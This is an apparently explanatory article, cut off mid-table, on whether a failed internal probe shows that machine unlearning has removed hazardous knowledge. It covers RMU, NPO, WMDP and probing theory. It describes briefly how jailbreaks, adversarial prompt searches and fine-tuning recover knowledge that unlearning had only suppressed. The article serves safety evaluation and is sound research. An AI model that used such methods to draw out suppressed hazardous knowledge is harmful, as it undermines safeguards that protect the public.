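# Whether a Dangerous Capability Is Absent When Internal Searches Cannot Find It

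## Missing, hidden and present knowledge in a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The field grew out of privacy law. Regulations such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people demand that their data be erased, and companies that had already trained models on that data wanted a cheaper way to comply than retraining from scratch. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to hazardous knowledge, such as how to engineer a virus or attack a power grid. Large language models learn some of this from their training text. Developers train them to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge remains in the model, where people who get around the refusal can reach it.

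One way to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model is to examine the model's internal activity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of their unlearned models to pick out the right answers to four-option questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity. The classifier did only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They took this as a sign that their method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

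The general inference is that if nobody can find the hazardous knowledge inside a model, the model no longer has it. An appendix to the same paper gives a reason to doubt this, since further training on cybersecurity text brought an unlearned model's scores back.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It computes these probabilities using a large set of stored numbers, its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to turn one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the model computes new ones for each input.

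Training sets a model's weights. The training program computes a number called the loss, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual next token. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is more training of this kind, done after the main run on a smaller, more selective set of text. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

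A model's knowledge is in its weights, but nobody can yet look up a fact there as they would in a database. Researchers have to infer what a model knows from its outputs, or from the activations that the weights produce on particular inputs. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) states that there is no true oracle for the knowledge in a model's parameters.

### Three states that can look alike

Suppose a model fails a question about reverse genetics, the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. It may never have learned the answer. The knowledge may instead be suppressed, meaning that the model learned it and still stores it, but a later change to the weights prevents the model from using it. Or the knowledge may be stored and usable, and the model failed because it refused to answer or the tester worded the question badly. A better prompt exposes usable knowledge fairly quickly,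 but telling suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge is much harder.

*Compared to What?* (2026) deliberately builds models in each state: one that learned a set of facts, one that never saw them, and others in which the facts are suppressed. The suppressed models answered questions about the facts as rarely as the never-taught model did, so the two kinds could not be told apart by their behaviour.

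The never-taught model is also the usual standard for success. Call the material that a model should lose the forget set, and the material it should keep the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning by comparison with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, a never-exposed model. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions: the procedure must produce each possible set of weights as often as retraining would. Approximate unlearning relaxes this to

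$$\mathrm{Dist}(\text{unlearned}, \text{retrained}) \le \tau,$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. The distance may concern weights or only behaviour, and that choice settles a good deal of what a claim of success is worth. Two models can behave alike on every question in a test and still differ in how fast they would learn the answers.

Other papers define these categories differently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning may recover some of it. That criterion suits settings where users can only prompt the model, but it is too weak where they can also train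 it. Removal must then leave the model as if it had never learned the material.

### Reading a model's activations

The basic instrument is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a way to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. A researcher runs many labelled inputs through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and trains a small separate model of the form

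$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

to predict the label. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are all that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The model's own weights do not change. For a four-option question the labels are the four options, and the researcher scores the probe on questions left out of its training; Li and colleagues used half of their questions for training and half for testing. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the answer in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. If it fails, it has ruled out only that form, in that layer, for those inputs.

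The logit lens needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, working mainly with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After its 48 layers, the largest GPT-2 multiplies a list of 1,600 activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of 50,257 tokens. The lens applies the same multiplication to activations from earlier layers, which gives a provisional prediction at each one. These predictions are often sensible. After the words "GPT-3, an", for example, middle layers gave high scores to words like "enormous". The predictions then tend to move towards the model's final one, often settling well before the last layer.

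After unlearning, the logit lens can detect an answer that forms in the middle of the network and disappears before the output. But it translates activations only into next-token predictions, and nostalgebraist warned that it shows only some of what is going on.

### How the main unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest idea. Ordinary training makes the forget set more probable, so gradient ascent runs the procedure backwards. Writing $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, the method minimises

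$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

over the forget set. As the probability approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so there is always more loss to gain. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed what follows. In a simple classifier the push on an already forgotten example does not shrink, and in a language model the weights drift away until general ability falls to zero and the output is gibberish. They called this catastrophic collapse. Adding an ordinary training loss on the retain set helps, but the two losses pull against each other.

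Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), gives the loss a floor:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating shows that NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent update by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This multiplier starts at 1, because $r$ starts at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, it falls to about 18 per cent once an answer has become ten billion times less probable, and it keeps shrinking as the answer becomes less probable still. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

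Both losses only push down the probability of the answer. They don't include the probability that a never-exposed model would give it, or refer to where in the network the knowledge is stored. Training can therefore reduce them by changing the last steps, which turn activations into words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues from information theory that an insensitive decoder, the stage that produces the words, can leave very little information visible in the output, while the amount left in the hidden activations depends on the layers beneath.

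Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works on the activations themselves. They draw a random direction $u$ once, choose a scale $c$, and pick a layer. On the forget set, training pulls the layer's activations $h$ towards the fixed point $cu$. On the retain set, it holds them near their old values $h_0$:

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{forget}\,\|h - cu\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{retain}\,\|h - h_0\|^2,$$

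with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The idea is that unusually large activations in an early layer leave the later layers unable to process hazardous text.

Two details of RMU affect how to interpret a failed probe. First, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the forget term into the distance between the average activation and $cu$, plus the spread of the activations around that average. Lowering the term therefore pulls the activations of all forget-set tokens together. A probe distinguishes answers by differences between activations, so RMU comes close to training directly for a poor probe score at that layer. Second, Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it, so every other layer keeps exactly the weights it had when the model could answer.

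Researchers do not agree on what to call the results. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs, and RMU as obfuscating internal representations. The first classification is based on what the methods' designers intended, which is not evidence of what the weights still contain.

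### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security; an earlier draft had 4,157. The unlearning method RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent in biology and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent in cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent in biology. RMU was less precise on closely related subjects, and also lowered performance in introductory virology and computer security.

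WMDP is a proxy by design, because a public list of truly dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of those facts, and its writers removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private check. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which is decent support for the choice of subject matter.

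WMDP scores are weaker evidence of capability than of knowledge. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a model that recognises the right option among four may be unable to plan them or to find the mistake in a failed experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high scores have this limit. They are more confident that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help, but this assumes that the score reflects what the model stores, and a model can score low because its knowledge is suppressed. WMDP also has no natural comparison model that was never exposed to the material because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, it names a domain of ability and not a definite part of the training data.

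*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this last problem by using invented facts, which no model could already know. GPT-4 generated 200 fictional authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Training another copy without those authors takes little compute and gives a true never-exposed model. The main measure is the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a reworded right answer, adjusted for length. A low ratio shows that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives, even if it has stopped reciting it. A statistical test then compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the never-exposed one. This setup is less realistic because the model learns the facts in a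 short bout of fine-tuning, and they may be easier to remove than knowledge met many times in the main training run.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria serve the owner of the data: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was trained on it. The other three serve the company running the model, which wants to keep the model's general ability, remove large amounts of text, and handle one removal request after another. Most of the eight methods tested reduced recitation and question answering to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training data. A method can fail the leakage criterion by suppressing the text too strongly, because an abnormally low probability for a passage is also a sign that the model was trained on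 it.

### Who needs to know

A developer that serves a model through an interface controls what users can do with it. Users see the model's words and perhaps probabilities. Even if they can fine-tune the model, Li and colleagues note that the developer can apply unlearning afterwards, before the tuned model goes into use. For this developer, suppression that withstands clever prompting may be enough. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would force a hazardous answer. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. This is encouraging, though they tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

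A developer that releases the weights loses that control. Anyone can then fine-tune the model for as long as they like on whatever data they have, and the developer cannot recall it. Li and colleagues state that their work does not address relearning in this setting. Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing it at the output, whereas data protection law may require removal. Suppressing harmful knowledge seems sufficient only if the model stays behind an interface and its weights are not public.

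An outside auditor often has less evidence than the developer whose claim is being judged. The auditor may have the weights or only the interface, and will seldom have a version of the model that was never exposed to the knowledge, since making one for a large system means repeating most of its training. More records from the developer would not always help, because in some scenarios nobody can verify unlearning even with the complete history of the training run, according to a 2022 result by Thudi and others that Maini and colleagues cite.

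## What a failed probe can and cannot show

Researchers have read low probe scores as a sign of missing information since the method was new. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) quotes one early paper that took low accuracy to suggest that a model does not represent a property, and another that drew the same conclusion but allowed that the model might hold the property in a form that is not useful. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) makes the same inference. It compares a model with a converted version whose weights take only three values. A linear probe on the original's final layer picked the right answer to 43.76 per cent of MMLU exam questions. On the converted model it scored 26.19 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and the paper concludes that specialist knowledge is substantially absent from the converted model's activations.

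The same paper first tested the probe on artificial activations. The probe scored 100 per cent when the activations held the answer in linear form and about chance when they held no answer. This is a sensible check, but it leaves out activations that hold the answer in a form a linear probe cannot read.

A probe's score depends on the type of decoder, the layer, the inputs and the labelled examples used to train it, and changing any of these can turn failure into success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formally states an asymmetry between positive and negative results. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's activations on them must differ, but if it gives the same output, the activations may or may not differ. A probe can therefore prove that a distinction is present, but it can prove that one is absent only if its output preserves all the information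 in the activations. A linear probe that reduces several thousand activations to four scores loses much of that information.

### Usable information

Shannon's information theory measures what $X$ reveals about $Y$ as the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ once $X$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

Shannon information takes no account of how hard it is to compute $Y$ from $X$, so it is a poor guide to what a model knows. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's activations carry exactly as much Shannon information about a property as the sentence that produced them. They assumed only that no two sentences give the same activations, so that someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the activations. The text of a biology exam question determines its right answer, so the activations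 determine it too, whether the model knows the subject well or was trained on no biology at all.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer instead. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability distribution over $Y$. The family must also let the observer ignore the input. Then

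$$L_X = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log f[x](y)], \qquad L_\varnothing = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log f[\varnothing](y)], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}} = L_\varnothing - L_X.$$

Here $L_X$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the allowed set $\mathcal{V}$ can reach given $X$ (inf means the greatest lower bound), and $L_\varnothing$ is the lowest without $X$. The usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is how much access to $X$ lowers the loss. It equals Shannon information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and it is what a linear probe estimates when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear ones.

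Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same Shannon information as its plain text when the public key is known. Ordinary language-processing methods can extract almost nothing from the message until it is decrypted. Computation such as decryption can therefore create usable information, even though it cannot create Shannon information.

The layers of a network do something similar, so the choice of layer matters. A layer cannot add Shannon information about the input, yet *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* found that linear classifiers predict labels better from deeper layers. A probe on an early layer can therefore fail to find an answer that later layers compute.

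The supply of labels matters because a probe only estimates usable information from a sample. For $N$ labelled examples and log-probabilities between $-B$ and $B$, Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate is off by no more than

$$4\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise in $N$ examples, so richer families need more labels. Even linear probes can have too few. Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a four-option linear probe on them has over 16,000 parameters. Li and colleagues trained theirs on at most about 2,000 WMDP questions. With so few labels, a probe can fit its training questions and fail on new ones even where a good linear readout exists.

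### Two bits and their XOR

Suppose a layer's activations store two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fact of interest is $y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Best logistic probe | Rule: 1 if $a + b > ½$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 (wrong) |

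A logistic-regression probe predicts $p = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + c)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slopes of its average loss with respect to $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)a], \qquad \mathbb{E}[(p-y)b], \qquad \mathbb{E}[p-y].$$

When all three parameters are zero, $p$ is ½ everywhere. The fact $y$ also averages ½ overall, among the cases where $a$ is 1, and among the cases where $b$ is 1, so the slope of the loss is zero in all three parameters. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, this is its minimum. The loss there is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability; one nat lower means a probability about 2.7 times smaller). A probe with no input does equally well, so the linearly usable information is exactly zero. But the two bits together determine $y$ completely, so the Shannon information is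 the full $\log 2$.

A linear classifier can still reach 75 per cent accuracy on a fact about which the best logistic probe is entirely uncertain. The rule in the last column is linear and gets three of the four cases right, though no linear rule can get all four. In practice, a finite sample leaves the probe's weights slightly off zero, so its accuracy when forced to choose depends largely on chance variation in the sample.

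A little more computation solves the problem, since

$$y = a + b - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1).$$

One nonlinear unit is enough, and a later layer of the model could supply it.

Real models may seldom store facts as XORs that a linear probe cannot read. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that XORs of features are often linearly readable in models. But in the toy network that the paper analyses, reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a single feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, and this penalty affects what a linear probe will find.

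A more realistic worry is probably superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through a case in which two features push one activation in opposite directions. If each feature is on with probability $p$, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however small $p$ is. A decoder that first sets negative values to zero explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, or 99 per cent when each feature is on one time in a hundred. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure from trained language models more accurately than comparable linear probes did, in several languages. Linear erasure has the same limit as linear probes, because it removes from activations only what those probes can use.

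### Why activations do not bound weights

A probe is also limited by the chosen inputs, because it depends on the model's weights only through the activations they produce on those inputs. If two sets of weights produce the same activations on them, every decoder, even a perfect one, gives both sets the same score.

It is easy to construct such a pair. Let one unit in a network add

$$m \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot x - t)$$

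to the activations, where $x$ is what the unit receives from the layer below and $m$ is a list of numbers that stores a fact. If $w \cdot x$ stays below the threshold $t$ on every probing input, the unit adds nothing, whatever $m$ contains. The weights could store the fact, a false version of it or random numbers, and the activations would be identical. A better decoder cannot help here. A different input might push $w \cdot x$ over the threshold, and so might a small change to $t$. Position in the network matters too, because weights in later layers have no effect on the activations at the probed layer. A probe at layer 7 gives no evidence about what layers 8 to 32 store.

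Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to probes as a test of unlearning because probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, yet jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a safeguard) can still draw the knowledge out. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so they must have held the knowledge when the probe failed. A probe trained on the jailbreak prompts might have succeeded, but the result would then depend on the choice of inputs, and nobody can try them all.

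Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of weights. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

This means if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

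This is Shannon information, but it differs from the information a probe measures. In a probing experiment, the weights are fixed and the answer varies from question to question. Deeb and Roger instead consider a single question and vary the fact itself, along with the training that would have followed from it. A probe that scores at chance therefore puts no upper limit on their quantity. Their standard is also strict, since even an encrypted copy of the fact in the weights would count as a failure to remove it.

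### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also give a false positive by learning the answers during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect this. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

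| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also correct a misleading null result. The large nonlinear probe scored 97.0 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 97.1 per cent on an untrained version of the network, but selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and only 1.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that training added nothing about parts of speech. An unlearned model and a never-exposed one could likewise get equal scores for different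 reasons.

Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe, which was the most selective in the paper's other tests, still scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. Each exam question, for example, appears only once, so if every question has its own random answer, no probe can beat chance on new questions and the control is uninformative.

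A control for exam questions has to rule out whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that predict whether copying in an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hazardous knowledge, the shortcuts to rule out would include topic and recurring technical terms.

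### The case for stronger decoders

If linear probes miss nonlinear information, the natural remedy is a stronger probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the best one available. If a probe $q$ predicts a property $T$ from activations $R$ with average loss $H_q(T|R)$, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T|R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information a representation contains about a property, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. A probe that performs at chance gives a bound of about zero, so the information may still be there. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" also argues against choosing probes by selectivity, because selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

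A stronger decoder can find answers that a weaker one misses, but it can also score well without finding them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities. Nadaf steered each model by adding to its activations a fixed list of numbers computed from examples of the task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering produced correct answers although the logit lens could not find them at any layer. A small nonlinear probe found the answers in five of these. But a control task exposed six false successes on naming an object's colour, where probes had scored above 82 per cent by exploiting how often each colour occurred.

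No decoder found the answers in the other five combinations. Nadaf applied the logit lens to prompts without steering, so the model may not have computed the answers in those runs. Steering may have triggered a computation that the weights could already perform.

The risk grows as the decoder becomes more capable. Some recent methods use an entire language model to describe another model's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested one such decoder on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3 as both the decoder and the model under study, the decoder averaged 64 per cent. Llama 3 scored the same when given only the original text. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the input from the activations, which would let a decoder recover the question and answer it from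 its own knowledge. When the decoder had knowledge that the other model lacked, it often used that knowledge in its answers. A decoder like this, used to check for unlearning, could therefore report knowledge of virology in a model that was never trained on the subject.

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They accept that researchers would learn about language, but not about the particular model, from a perfect probe, and they recommend studying how easily information can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this by the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is long if the probe must learn the task from scratch, even if the probe eventually becomes accurate. If the message were shorter for an unlearned model than for a never-exposed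 one, the unlearned model's activations would still be making the task easier. Equal lengths would be weaker evidence, because this measure also depends on which inputs are chosen to produce the activations.

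## Erasing information from activations and watching behaviour

A probe may read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. To test whether the model uses it, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting the property from the activations, running the rest of the model on the edited activations, and measuring how much its performance drops. If a model relies on information about which words are nouns to predict text, deleting that information should make its predictions worse.

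Elazar and colleagues first run an ordinary probe, reasoning that a model cannot use information the probe fails to find. This reasoning holds for their main experiments, in which they edited the last layer and treated everything after it as a single matrix multiplication, but not for earlier layers, where the rest of the model can decode more than a linear probe can.

### Iterative nullspace projection

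Their deletion method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues designed it to remove gender from representations of words. For a property with two values, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to predict the property from the activations $h$.
2. Subtract from every $h$ its component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

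3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, subtract its direction too, and repeat until new classifiers do about as well as always guessing the commonest value.

After step 2, $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every input, so the first classifier can no longer detect the property. The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. For a property with $k$ values, each round removes up to $k$ directions.

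A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose two activations each average one unit higher when the property is present, which is half the time, and have independent Gaussian noise with variances of 4 and 1. The best linear classifier gives the less noisy activation four times the weight of the other, and it is right 71 per cent of the time. But the averages of the two groups differ along the direction (1, 1), so removing the classifier's direction, (1, 4), leaves some of the difference, and a second classifier is still right 57 per cent of the time. Removing the second classifier's direction as well erases the property, but it also erases everything else in the two activations, including the gap between them, which has the same distribution whether or not the property is present.

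### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, an early Google language model that predicts words from the text on both sides and has 768 activations per token. They removed information about six properties, one at a time: each word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence (its dependency label), fine and coarse parts of speech, named entities such as people and places, and the starts and ends of phrases. In the first set of experiments, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94 per cent.

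Each result has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, since any large edit does damage. The other appends the true value of the deleted property to the edited activations and trains the prediction layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the drop in accuracy.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word prediction: property removed (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property given back (%) |
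|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The dependency result is weak, because erasing 738 random directions does nearly as much harm. The result for coarse parts of speech is more convincing. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, erasing this information still cut accuracy from 57 to 33 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the random control. The errors were also consistent with losing part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell far more for conjunctions than for nouns, and in some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

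The main finding is that probe accuracy did not track importance. A probe could identify phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was erased. Dependency labels were the hardest property to read and appeared to matter most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six points are too few to rule out a real correlation, so the main evidence for the finding is the result for phrase starts.

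### Erased information at later layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers above. When BERT's input included the word, these probes could largely recover coarse part of speech, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal after removal from any of the first seven layers. Removal from higher layers did more lasting damage, with drops of 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, the pattern reversed, and no later probe scored above 42.1 per cent after removal from the second layer.

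Later layers can still recover a property after INLP, because INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to a set of word vectors and cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

More precise erasure does not prevent this. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied a model that estimates the redshift of galaxies, a measure of their distance. They erased the apparent size of each galaxy from the output of the first of the model's 12 blocks. This reduced the variation in size that a linear probe could explain there from 90 per cent to zero. After the attention step of the next block, a new probe explained 91 per cent, the same as in the unedited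 model. The edit still made redshift harder to read at the end of the network, by about five times as much as a control edit did, so the rebuilt information did not fully replace the original.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated training with a formula. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the property, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every activation has zero covariance with every class:

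$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big) = 0.$$

In words, the average activations must be the same in every class. The half of the proof showing that this condition is sufficient is short. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at that class's average activations. With a convex loss, replacing the outputs within a class with their average cannot increase the average loss. So if every class has the same average activations, a constant prediction does at least as well as any linear predictor. Activations can meet this condition and still determine the answer, as the two bits in the XOR example do.

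Many edits would equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average, among all edits that multiply them by a matrix and add a constant. For two classes its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how strongly $x$ shows the property, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. A simpler method, mean projection, from Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, subtracts the ordinary component along $\delta$. In the earlier example with two activations, the mean squared change is 2.1 for LEACE, 3.0 for mean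 projection and 5.5 for INLP.

The difference is larger in real models. To erase 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than chance. Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer from the bottom up, fitting each edit to the activations produced by the already edited layers below. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, removing part of speech in this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly encoded grammar. An older and cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on it.

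LEACE's guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee that holds within each class of a task. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted the same limitation in INLP: gender might be unreadable across all professions together but still readable among nurses alone. Likewise, erasing a hazardous subject across a mixed set of questions could leave it readable in questions about one virus.

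### The 2025 correction

INLP's collateral damage affects the original BERT results. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six experiments with all three erasers. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after erasing the same number of random directions in brackets.

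| Property removed | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
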